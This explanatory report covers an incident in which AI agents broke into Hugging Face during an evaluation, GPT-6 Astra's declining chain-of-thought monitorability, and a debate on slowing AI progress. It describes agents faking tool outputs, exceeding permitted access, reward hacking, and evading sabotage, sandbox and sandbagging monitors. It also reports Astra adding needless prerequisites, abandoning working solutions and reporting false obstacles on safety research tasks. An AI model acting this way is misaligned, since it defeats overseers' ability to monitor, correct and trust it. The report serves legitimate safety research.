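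The record of actions was less secure. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained faked tool outputs. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more convincing fakes would have been harder to find, and the search missed at least one known case. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The investigators found altered outputs in transcripts OpenAI had given them, so either the two reports refer to different logs or one of them is wrong.

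Most transcripts were also missing short stretches of activity. The investigators estimate that they had records of a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. Early on 12 July, a large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators do not know why they stopped or how they would have tried to pass their tasks.

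Even complete reasoning could be hard to follow. One agent wrote, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" This makes sense only to a reader who knows that several agents had agreed to let one of them manage a shared file, that the file had disappeared, and that the agent writing was wondering whether to replace it. OpenAI allowed the investigators to print only thirty raw snippets. They paraphrased others and marked where they were unsure what the agent had meant, but outsiders cannot check those paraphrases against the originals.

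People did not read most of the text either. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The AI analysis ran to well over a thousand pages and contained errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it was misleading them, although they did not catch it lying.

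### If the agents had reasoned without text

One of the investigators wrote, in a post archived by The Code, that despite these problems they had gained "a pretty good aggregate understanding" of the agents' reasoning on important topics, such as whether the agents knew their behaviour was undesired, how they thought about deception and why they helped one another. The investigator added that overseeing AIs is difficult and looks likely to get harder. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

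The inquiry would have been much weaker on those topics if the agents had reasoned in their internal states. The investigators would still have had the timeline, the messages and evidence of the damage, but they would have lost most of the evidence about what the agents knew and whom they meant to deceive. Because the main model was locked away, they could not have looked for that evidence elsewhere. Even the messages were available partly by luck, because the agents happened to need one another's help. A single agent would have left evidence only of its actions. Designs that let models reason more without writing would therefore make incidents like this one harder to explain.

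### Reading afterwards and monitoring live

Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it had already reported the attack to law enforcement, without knowing whom to blame. OpenAI had received several earlier signals:

- 26 May: around this date, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
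- 27 June: a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop.
- 5 July: OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and took it offline.
- 7 July: cybersecurity evaluations resumed.
- 11–13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- 19 July: a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems.
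- 20 July: OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack. It announced this the next day.

None of the alerts on this list came from a CoT monitor. OpenAI says its CoT monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads such as these evaluations. Its nearly complete coverage of coding traffic therefore did not help here.

OpenAI halted work on the model mainly responsible and said it would extend CoT monitoring to every workload in which a model is connected to tools. By late August, the monitoring covered reinforcement learning and evaluations of frontier models. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor raising an alert, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If on-call staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

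OpenAI claims that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, although the independent investigators did not assess it and OpenAI made it after studying the incident closely. Within six hours of the main message board opening, and about two days before the break-in, 76 agents had posted on it. A monitor with only a 5 percent chance of catching each agent would have had a 98 percent chance of catching at least one, if the chances were independent. In practice, a monitor that misses one agent will tend to miss others that reason in the same way, but these agents were often very explicit.

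Catching one agent would not have been enough, because somebody would also have had to see why that alert mattered among all the others from tens of thousands of runs, in a test where many agents were looking for ways to cheat. On 27 June staff traced an alert to the right evaluation but let the evaluation continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this and similar lapses as failures to act as well as to notice.

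Live detection might not have needed the chain of thought, either. OpenAI tested a reviewer model, already available to its customers, that checks risky commands before they run. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Breaking into another company is more conspicuous than a subtle bias or a deliberately poor test result.

Reading the reasoning afterwards is easier, because the reader knows what happened, can search for it by name and can take days. To look for the origins of the behaviour, OpenAI reviewed reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past runs. It found that cheating, and probing systems outside the task, had become more common during training that contributed to the main model. In one case, an agent had to give a post on a mock social media site a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The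 agent took control of its machine to change the time, and training rewarded it. OpenAI can now look for similar rewards and remove them. But some of this evidence was already in its training records before the attack, in text that a monitor could have read.

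## GPT-6 Astra and the measured decline in monitorability

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor through its chain of thought (CoT) than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra left less incriminating evidence in its reasoning and had much more control over what it wrote there. It could also evade some monitors when testers told it to.

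OpenAI reported in the same document that Astra misbehaved less than Sol, with roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the flags came from a monitor that reads reasoning, as OpenAI's production monitor does, a model that reveals less in its reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI has other evidence of improvement, including tests of whether Astra respects security boundaries, so lower monitorability probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

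### Control over the chain of thought

OpenAI ran CoT-Control, with its instructions about how to write the chain of thought, and compared chains of similar length.

| Model | Chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra did better on all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction, so one easy instruction cannot account for the rise. The table also understates the practical difference, because Astra usually writes shorter chains than Sol, and shorter chains are easier to control.

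In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about something else. Sol named a likely official in its reasoning anyway. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by a window, then answered correctly. Its chain of thought would have given a monitor no information about the answer, although the question only required recalling a fact and could be answered without written reasoning.

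The earlier reassurance, that a model unable to avoid a single word is unlikely to manage a complicated deception, does not apply to Astra.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before its release and found a similar increase. In AISI's version of the test, Astra followed the instruction in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for Sol. Like earlier models, Astra had considerably less control over longer stretches of reasoning.

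### What fell in ordinary tests

OpenAI also ran its monitorability evaluations without encouraging Astra to hide anything. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and varied what the monitor had access to.

| What the monitor saw | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap in long chains |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

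Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI set both models to medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much shorter chains than Sol and scored lower on almost every test. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length.

Some of the gap remained even then. In one health test, a patient's opinion about the diagnosis shifted both GPT-5.5's and Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like independent medical grounds. Astra also stayed harder to monitor on a test of destructive actions.

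On coding tasks with no honest solution, Astra tended to describe a cheat as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described it as getting around a restriction. OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning, though not necessarily a sign of deliberate concealment. A monitor that looks for admissions of guilt will miss the cheat whether the model is hiding it or has convinced itself that the workaround is legitimate.

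The higher scores for monitors that saw only actions and answers are partly good news. On the health test and a set of encoded science questions, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the information that had influenced them. But on SHADE-Arena, the test with a hidden side task, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra's monitorability score was higher only because it hid the leak less skilfully.

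### When testers asked Astra to evade monitors

OpenAI then tested Astra on tasks that gave it a reason to hide what it was doing. In one test, Astra had to do a normal coding task in a reconstruction of OpenAI's own systems while secretly carrying out an act of sabotage, such as disabling monitoring. In another, it had to break out of a sandbox (an environment that restricts what a model can reach) during a coding task. In a third, OpenAI told it to attack a decoy server and mentioned that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. For the sandbagging tests, OpenAI told it to do badly on purpose and avoid detection. OpenAI did not show the monitors these instructions.

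| Test | Monitor that read only the chain of thought | Monitor that read actions as well |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Missed Astra much more often than Sol | Missed almost nothing |
| Sandbox escape | Missed some escapes, mostly at low reasoning effort | Missed none |
| Attack on a decoy | Missed some attacks | Caught 100% |
| Sandbagging on multiple-choice questions | Caught under 11% | Caught almost none |
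| Sandbagging on coding tasks | Caught none | Caught 2.1% |

In the first three tests, reading the actions made up for most of what the chain of thought no longer revealed. This comparison is more relevant to OpenAI's own defences, because its production monitors read both the actions and the chain of thought. However, in the sabotage test, Astra had some success at keeping the production system from giving an incident the highest priority, which pages the security team. OpenAI also published a case in which Astra got past a specialised monitor that could see everything.

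The sandbagging results are worse because sandbagging leaves little evidence in an agent's actions. Disabling a monitoring service requires an observable change, but an agent that deliberately picks answer B instead of answer C looks exactly like one that made a mistake. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Astra's new abilities account for only part of that failure. A monitor that read only the chain of thought and looked specifically for sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors on the multiple-choice questions, so monitorability clearly declined for that monitor. But the monitor that also read actions was the first layer of OpenAI's general production system, and it caught almost none of Sol's sandbagging on those questions either, even when Sol hadn't been told to evade detection. A full-record monitor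 designed to find sandbagging might do better.

Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide how heavily to guard a model, so a model that could fail those tests unnoticed might get weaker safeguards than it needs. A similar problem could affect tests of monitorability. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable on the coding tasks with no honest solution, the monitor caught less of its cheating, but asking it to be more monitorable made no difference.

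All these results show what Astra could do when told to misbehave. OpenAI had to instruct it to attack the decoy because it rarely did so by itself. The decoy test did include one hint of spontaneous evasion. When OpenAI mentioned the monitor but did not ask Astra to avoid it, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and some successful attacks contained none. Without that mention, the monitor had caught every attack. Mentioning the monitor had no such effect in the sandbagging tests.

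### No sign of reasoning in code

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside text about something else. Its researchers chose maths problems that Astra needed 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, then asked it to solve one secretly during a software task and hide the numerical answer in its code. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor with access to the whole record caught it every time.

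OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) infers that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". If that is right, Astra could conceal a quick act of sabotage but not a long and difficult plan.

The maths test is good evidence against hidden coding but weaker evidence for that inference. The monitor knew it was looking for irrelevant maths, which stands out in a software project, and every step of the secret task was incriminating. Harmful work often requires the same reasoning as legitimate work. For example, an intruder and a repair engineer both need to know how a company's network fits together. An agent could write out all of that difficult reasoning and omit only its purpose. Similarly, in Bürger and colleagues' medical experiments, models that needed their chain of thought still left out a factor that influenced the answer, even though they had no intent to deceive.

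### Poor work that nobody requested

In November, OpenAI described a case in which Astra underperformed without being told to. According to the company's account, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, researchers noticed that when they gave Astra safety and alignment work, it added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself.

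They then built a coding test with matched tasks, some framed as safety research and others as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10 percent of the items on a hidden marking scheme under the safety framing and about 16 percent under the capabilities framing. In most of the original sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

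Sol had not behaved this way. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that Astra was following a strategy. He thought a simpler explanation was that it found the tasks dubious but avoided refusing openly. Telling it to be careful increased the gap by half, which fits his explanation. Brief ethical doubts in the chain of thought also gave some warning of the poor work. Whatever the motive, people discovered the problem by noticing bad results, and researchers who rely on Astra for safety work may not notice every time.

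### Recurrent depth and the press report

Shortly before OpenAI published the system card, Amir Efrati reported in The Information that Astra used a technique called recurrent depth. The model passes the same input through some of its layers several times before it writes a token, which allows more latent reasoning.

A small hypothetical model with ten layers shows the effect. Each layer counts as one sequential step. The six middle layers can repeat, with two ordinary layers before them and two after.

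| Passes through the middle layers | Sequential steps before a token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 6 + 2 = 10 |
| 2 | 2 + 12 + 2 = 16 |
| 3 | 2 + 18 + 2 = 22 |
| 100 | 2 + 600 + 2 = 604 |

The right-hand column shows, in simplified form, the model's opaque serial depth, or how much sequential computation it can do without producing readable text. Suppose a plan takes 15 steps, each of which depends on the last. With one pass, the model has to write something down partway through, and a monitor can read it. With two passes, it can finish the plan before writing anything. With 100 passes, it could do most of its thinking without writing it down, and its chain of thought might contain little more than conclusions.

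Efrati's source, who knew about Astra's development, thought the limitation was not necessarily serious in Astra itself. But people inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried that developers would take the technique much further. The 2025 joint paper had warned about this kind of architecture.

The report caused alarm. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He recognised that Astra seemed to do only a limited amount of opaque reasoning, and was mainly afraid of what would follow. His colleague Buck Shlegeris pointed out that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively. Others were calmer. One compared the technique to adding a few more layers, and said she would change her mind if Astra did the equivalent of about 100 runs before writing each token.

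About four hours after the story appeared, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If GPT-4 were the ten-layer model in the example, his limit would allow two passes but not three. He said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from causing "a race into unmonitorability".

Pachocki's reply persuaded some of the critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, said the architecture was less bad than he had assumed. The reply rules out anything like 100 passes, but outsiders had to take Pachocki's word for it because OpenAI had never published GPT-4's architecture. It also covers only present models and places no limit on later ones. Even a factor of two matters for monitoring, because it could double the length of the plans a model can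 complete without writing out its reasoning.

### How much Astra can do without writing

A model's depth sets only an upper limit on how many sequential steps it can do unseen. To measure how well models use those steps, AISI gave them competition maths problems and did not let them write any reasoning. It rated each problem by how long a strong student would need to solve it, then estimated the rating at which a model succeeds half the time.

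AISI's first results appeared in OpenAI's system card. Its later results come from a report it published on 2 December, as described in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

| Published | GPT-6 Astra | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| September | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| December | About 40 minutes | About 6 minutes (highest of the earlier models) |

Astra's level was almost nine times Sol's in the September figures and almost seven times the best earlier model's in the December figures. The ratios have different baselines, so they don't need to match, but both show a very large increase.

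In September, AISI warned that contamination might have inflated its estimate for Astra, since some of the problems could have been in the training data, allowing the model to recall answers instead of working them out. The higher figure in December does not by itself remove this doubt, because a model that had memorised some problems would do well on them again. But even if Astra's true figure in September had been half the estimate, it would still have been more than four times Sol's.

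These minutes measure how difficult a problem is for a person, and they don't convert simply into sequential steps. A problem that takes a student nine times as long may not need a chain of reasoning nine times as deep, so a large jump in this test could reflect only a modest increase in depth. The figures also cover only maths, which may be a poor guide to how much of a break-in or a deception a model could plan silently.

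AISI found two other obstacles to monitoring Astra. First, its reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with no clear meaning, although AISI's staff could generally follow it. AISI also found preliminary evidence that the reasoning became less readable in the later turns of a long task. Second, outside users receive only summaries to monitor in place of the raw reasoning, and these were often missing, with up to 80 percent absent in long simulated cyberattacks.

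In September, AISI had not had time to test Astra as an agent, and it made no claim about how monitorable the model was overall.

### AISI's forecast and its December results

AISI had predicted a decline of this kind. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on the literature, AISI's own analysis and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups. It examined what could make five sources of information about a model less useful, including the model's behaviour, chain of thought and internal activity. It concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes effectively.

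By December, Taylor and colleagues had tracked many of these properties in models that AISI tested before release. They reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

According to 凤凰网, the December report includes an experiment relevant to whether monitors can rely on actions alone. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm. The rate was below 15 percent for earlier models and 32 percent for the newest model tested, which AISI identified only by the code name DERWENT.

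The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI also used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. Even so, a model that someone had persuaded or trained not to refuse would escape unnoticed at a rate closer to 45 percent.

This result looks less encouraging than OpenAI's finding that no sandbox escape by Astra got past a monitor with the full record. The two results do not contradict each other, because the experiments used different models, sandboxes and monitors, and only OpenAI's monitor could read reasoning. Together they suggest that developers should keep monitoring both reasoning and actions for as long as they can, since each may reveal something the other does not.

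The monitor in AISI's experiment caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Short, easy acts are thus the hardest to detect, whether a monitor reads a model's actions or its reasoning. A stronger sandbox makes escapes easier to catch because it forces the model to do more visible work before it gets out.

### Why monitorability fell

The cause of the decline determines whether developers can reverse it. If a particular training method made Astra harder to monitor, OpenAI could change the method. If any sufficiently capable model becomes harder to monitor, the company would have to find a new approach or give up some capability.

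At the launch, OpenAI favoured general capability as the explanation. Korbak wrote that the company attributed the drop to "a jump in intelligence", and not to direct pressure on the chain of thought or changes in architecture. Three days after the system card, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gave a more detailed account of why OpenAI could rely less and less on CoT monitoring:

- Models now mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary around the reasoning they mean to leave alone.
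- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much more capable even when they write no reasoning.

The last two points are about capability, and the final one fits Anthropic's 2023 finding that larger models usually depended less on their written reasoning. Capability could also explain why Astra has more control, because a model that does not need the text to reach its answer can fill it with whatever it is told to write, as Astra did with the sunlit desk.

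Capability explains less well why control rose so suddenly, from 1.7 to 60.9 percent in two model generations. GPT-5.5 was more capable than GPT-5.4 but had less control over chains of equal length. In the tests published in March, reinforcement learning greatly reduced control, so if OpenAI used more of it to train Astra, control should have fallen. Capability may affect control only above some threshold, but something else could also have changed.

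Recurrent depth is an obvious candidate explanation for the decline because it was new in Astra and directly increases what a model can do without writing. It could also improve control indirectly, for the same reason that greater capability could. The main evidence against a large effect is Pachocki's statement about depth. A convincing test would train two models that differ only in whether they have the repeated layers, then run the same evaluations on both.

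Training data might have contributed too. Many web pages now discuss companies reading their models' chains of thought, and a model trained on those pages might write less when it expects a reader. That would fit Astra's behaviour in the decoy test, but it would not help Astra solve maths problems silently. Astra could also have learned a compressed style, or a habit of leaving things out, from text written by older models.

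Training pressure on the messages that developers supervise could also spill over into the chain of thought, even without direct pressure on it. Pachocki's first point makes this more likely. Astra's euphemisms about cheating are what one would expect from such spillover, though they are weak evidence for it. The automated system that OpenAI built after its grading accident would not detect the spillover, because it looks for graders that can see the reasoning.

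Most of the decline in monitorability on ordinary tests came from shorter chains of thought, and companies have a financial reason to shorten them because they pay for every token. Training that favours brief reasoning would put optimisation pressure on the chain of thought even if nobody cared about its content.

On 10 November OpenAI published the study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which covers pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the researchers examined changes in training from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and linked the decline in monitorability to growing capability but also to architecture, training methods and the effort to save computing power. This explanation is broader than the one Korbak gave in September, and somewhat more hopeful, because a developer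 can choose its architecture and training methods.

The researchers cautioned that some of their measurements were only proxies for the risk. A model's ability to change its chain of thought does not prove that it intends to deceive, and in some trials, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. Astra's 60.9 percent is therefore a reason for concern about what it might be able to do. The sabotage and sandbagging tests are more direct evidence, although they also depended mostly on instructions to misbehave.

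Pachocki thought the problems might be solvable. He hoped that a better understanding of how different training objectives interact would help OpenAI make its models easier to monitor again, and he wanted to combine CoT monitoring with monitors that read a model's internal activity. In November, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that OpenAI had found the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests, although monitors that also read its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

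## Would slower capability progress have delayed chain-of-thought monitoring?

Slower capability progress would probably have delayed chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring. Monitors that read a model's CoT became useful once models wrote long CoTs while doing difficult work, which they did only after developers had strong base models and had trained them to reason. If strong base models had arrived a year later, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 would probably have arrived later too. But this delay would not necessarily have been a loss, because slower progress might also have postponed the misbehaviour that monitors are used to detect and the changes that make reasoning harder to read.

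The most directly relevant arguments about pace date from December 2022 to September 2023, before o1 came out. They concern pauses and slowdowns in general, so applying them to CoT monitoring takes some interpretation, but some of their predictions have since been tested.

### The case that faster progress helped

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) argued that safety research depends on feedback, because researchers have to see how a system misbehaves, choose a correction and check whether it worked. A pause would have restricted them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She also considered alignment and capabilities "almost inseparable", because advances such as reinforcement learning from human feedback made models both better behaved and more useful.

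Belrose's historical evidence was the period before GPT-3 came out in 2020. Safety researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, debated philosophy and ran a few toy experiments. She considered most of this work a failure, and noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a leading group at the time, had said the same of its own efforts. She expected a pause to bring a similar "winter", in which false ideas would become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

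CoT monitoring partly fits this account. In 2022 Lanham could only propose a scanner for written reasoning, but by 2025 OpenAI could run one on a frontier model and catch it cheating. In OpenAI's second experiment, cheating without visible intent earned the reward, and training preserved it. This result corrected a claim in Belrose's essay. She wrote that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in training, is almost impossible to trick, and that it would tend to remove a secret plan because such a plan does not help a model earn good ratings.

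However, the comparison with the years before GPT-3 is imprecise. A pause in September 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, which could follow instructions, write code and reason in text when asked. In November 2023, Naihin and colleagues published their test of a monitor on AutoGPT's written thoughts. Researchers limited to such models would have learned less than they did from reasoning models, but much more than anyone could have before 2020.

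Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, made a more specific case in mid-2023 for language-model agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in steps that people can understand. Such an agent takes a step because a person would probably rate it highly, so it has less reason to exploit a badly chosen score. People can see what each step is for and intervene. The agent can also reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, and Christiano thought weaker models were less likely to hide their goals during training. He concluded that at any fixed level of capability, the world is safer if more of that capability comes from readable steps and less from larger models.

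Christiano also worried about an overhang, meaning capability that developers could gain quickly because they had neglected easy improvements. If companies spent billions on larger models and only millions on agents, a small investment in agents later could produce a sudden jump. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and found anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. He was still unsure whether better agents would help overall, and strongly discouraged people from accelerating them as a way to improve safety.

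A commenter predicted that developers would train agents end to end, using reinforcement learning on complicated tasks, and that the results would be hard to audit. Christiano guessed that this training would make at most a marginal difference to performance, and he expected the trained models to keep reasoning in steps that people could follow, at least on the surface.

Each of them was partly right. Reinforcement learning improved DeepSeek-R1-Zero's maths far more than marginally, yet its reasoning stayed mostly readable. Reasoning models therefore gave monitors the text Christiano had hoped for, but not the protection against reward hacking, because outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the test. His case for readable agents therefore only partly supports reasoning models.

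### What needed strong models and what did not

CoT monitoring came together in pieces, and slower progress would have delayed some of them much more than others.

| Piece | First available | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| The idea of automated oversight | August 2022 | Models that could reason when prompted |
| Tests of whether answers depend on the text | 2023 | Models large enough to benefit from reasoning |
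| Models trained to reason at length | September 2024 | A good base model and a little extra computing power |
| Serious cheating to catch | March 2025 | A model that could do long coding tasks |
| A real attack to investigate | July 2026 | Agents that could break into a company |

A slowdown starting in 2023 could not have delayed the idea of chain-of-thought monitoring, which Lanham had already published, and would hardly have delayed the faithfulness tests. Training a model to reason took few resources compared with building its base model, so the base model was the main constraint on developing reasoning models.

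It is unclear how good a base model had to be for reinforcement learning to work. GPT-4o, which came out four months before o1, solved 9 percent of the AIME problems. If every problem were equally hard, 16 attempts by a model at that level would include at least one right answer about 78 percent of the time, which is plenty for reinforcement learning to build on. Developers can also begin with easier problems, so a weaker model might have been enough. But DeepSeek's early attempts with small models failed, and nobody has shown that the method would have worked on the best models of early 2023.

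Researchers could have done some of the same monitoring research in a world with weaker models, since they have learned a surprising amount from small ones. For example, they taught one small model to hide its cheating from a monitor, and used others to show that monitoring can fail even when a model needs its chain of thought. Small models are convenient for this work because they have to write out their reasoning even on fairly easy problems.

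That conclusion has two limits. First, today's small models get part of their ability from large ones. DeepSeek's small models, for example, were trained on R1's outputs. Second, small models cannot do the most worrying things. The Hugging Face investigators learned how agents justify a break-in to themselves by reading the reasoning of agents that had carried one out. Belrose's argument about feedback is strongest for such behavior.

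A lack of interest also held monitoring back. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses penicillin to show that even very valuable technologies do not advance as fast as they could. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans every year. Similarly, fifteen months passed between Lanham's proposal and Naihin and colleagues' monitor, and other researchers were slow to take up the idea. Researchers could have done more with prompted agents in that time, and slower capability progress would have given them longer to try.

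### The replies to the case for speed

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the London AI company Conjecture, criticises people who advance capabilities in the name of safety. It disputes a view it attributes to Christiano, that developers should use up an overhang early so that nobody is surprised later. Conjecture objects that using up an overhang is the same as discovering new capabilities, and brings dangerous systems closer.

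Conjecture gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting. For a few years, it says, hardly anyone knew the technique outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on OpenAI's models. Once the technique became public, laboratories began to train models to reason this way. Conjecture claims that this delay "drastically slowed down progress".

This claim has little historical support. Christiano recalled that people discovered chain-of-thought prompting independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release in mid-2020, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained GPT-3. Google researchers published their paper in January 2022, about a year and a half after GPT-3's release. Christiano thinks the technique spread slowly because few people had access to the model and the technique did not yet work very well. If he is right, a lack of good models held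 it back more than a lack of publicity did.

Conjecture also argued that progress compounds, so a small push now can bring disaster much closer. Commenters pointed out a mistake in this reasoning. If capabilities grow exponentially, a push worth one month of progress brings every later milestone forward by only one month. Readable reasoning would both arrive and disappear a month earlier, so the time available for monitoring it would stay the same.

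Conjecture's warning about motives has held up better. Capability work attracts money and prestige, so people will readily find reasons to believe that it also helps safety. Conjecture wants those reasons to be overwhelming before anyone acts on them. The history of reasoning models supports some caution. Developers would have built these models whether or not anyone could monitor them, so their benefit to safety does not show that people who speed up AI to improve safety can predict the results.

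Grace argues that delaying dangerous AI would be valuable even if enormous efforts gained only a year or two. The benefits don't depend on reasoning models: researchers and policymakers would have more time to work, rival countries might reach an agreement, and the public might change its mind, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020.

She also considered that fast progress might be safer because it could be smoother, force progress to slow down later, or give safety researchers more advanced systems to study. She called these reasons plausible "but also plausibly wrong", and knew of no analysis that settled the matter. CoT monitoring is a good example of how more advanced systems can help safety research, but one example cannot show how often that benefit outweighs the time lost.

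### An illustration with dates

A simple model makes it easier to see what each kind of slowdown would do. It is only an illustration, and some of its dates are invented. Monitors are useful from the time readable reasoning appears until models stop reasoning readably or until the danger arrives, whichever comes first:

useful time = (date of loss, or date of danger if sooner) − date of appearance

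Readable reasoning appeared in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. If it is lost in September 2027, and the danger comes after that, monitors would be useful for 36 months.

| Scenario | Appears | Lost | Useful time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual pace | 20 | 56 | 36 months |
| Everything 1.5 times slower | 30 | 84 | 54 months |
| 12-month pause before month 20, no catch-up | 32 | 68 | 36 months |
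| The same pause, then 6 months of catch-up after the tool appears | 32 | 62 | 30 months |
| 12-month pause after month 20, then 6 months of catch-up | 20 | 62 | 42 months |
| Designs for latent reasoning delayed by 12 months | 20 | 68 | 48 months |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning delayed by 12 months | 32 | 56 | 24 months |

If all progress is 1.5 times slower, every event happens 1.5 times as long after January 2023. Chain-of-thought monitoring arrives 10 months later but stays useful for 18 months longer. In this model, a uniform slowdown always lengthens the useful period, because the date monitoring stops working is further from January 2023 than the date it arrives, and so moves by more. This result depends entirely on the assumption that everything slows down equally.

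The effect of a pause at a fixed capability level depends on its timing. A pause before month 20 delays the tool by a year and, at best, delays the loss by the same amount. If developers make up six of the lost months after the tool appears, because they have saved up ideas, money and chips, the loss is delayed by only six months and the useful time falls from 36 months to 30. If they make up those six months before the tool appears, it arrives in month 26 and the useful time is still 36 months.

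In this model, a pause that starts after month 20 never shortens the time that monitors are useful, because monitoring already exists by then. Even if developers catch up completely afterward, monitors are useful for the same 36 months, and researchers get a year to study AI models that aren't advancing.

The effect of delaying a single technique depends on the technique. Delaying latent reasoning adds a full year if latent reasoning is what ends readability. OpenAI's November 2026 study linked the decline in monitorability to several causes, so the real gain would probably be smaller. Delaying reinforcement learning on reasoning is the worst scenario in the table, because monitoring arrives a year late while everything that might end its usefulness stays on schedule. This is probably too pessimistic, because models without that training would also have been worse at long tasks such as intrusions,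 which would have delayed some of the danger.

In the model, monitorability is lost all at once, but in reality it declines gradually and at different rates for different tasks. By September 2026 (month 44), GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor. If the loss is dated to month 44, monitors are useful for 24 months at the actual pace and 36 months at the slower one, so slowing everything down still helps. The start date is also debatable, because researchers outside OpenAI could not read a strong reasoning model's full chains of thought until DeepSeek released R1 in month 24.

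### How much progress would have caught up

The effect of an early pause depends on how quickly developers catch up afterwards. *Cruxes for overhang*, published by AI Impacts, as was Grace's essay, considers a temporary limit on the computing power used in training. At one extreme, progress would resume at its old rate, so a one-year pause would leave AI permanently a year behind. At the other, developers would jump straight to where they would have been without the pause.

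AI Impacts expects something in between and gives reasons to doubt a full catch-up. A company learns from each large training run how to do the next one, so it would have trouble skipping a generation. AI products also bring in revenue, investors, talented staff and data about how people use them, and companies would have less of each after a pause. There would be no sudden jump if the policy ended gradually, or if developers could not evade it and governments did not reverse it.

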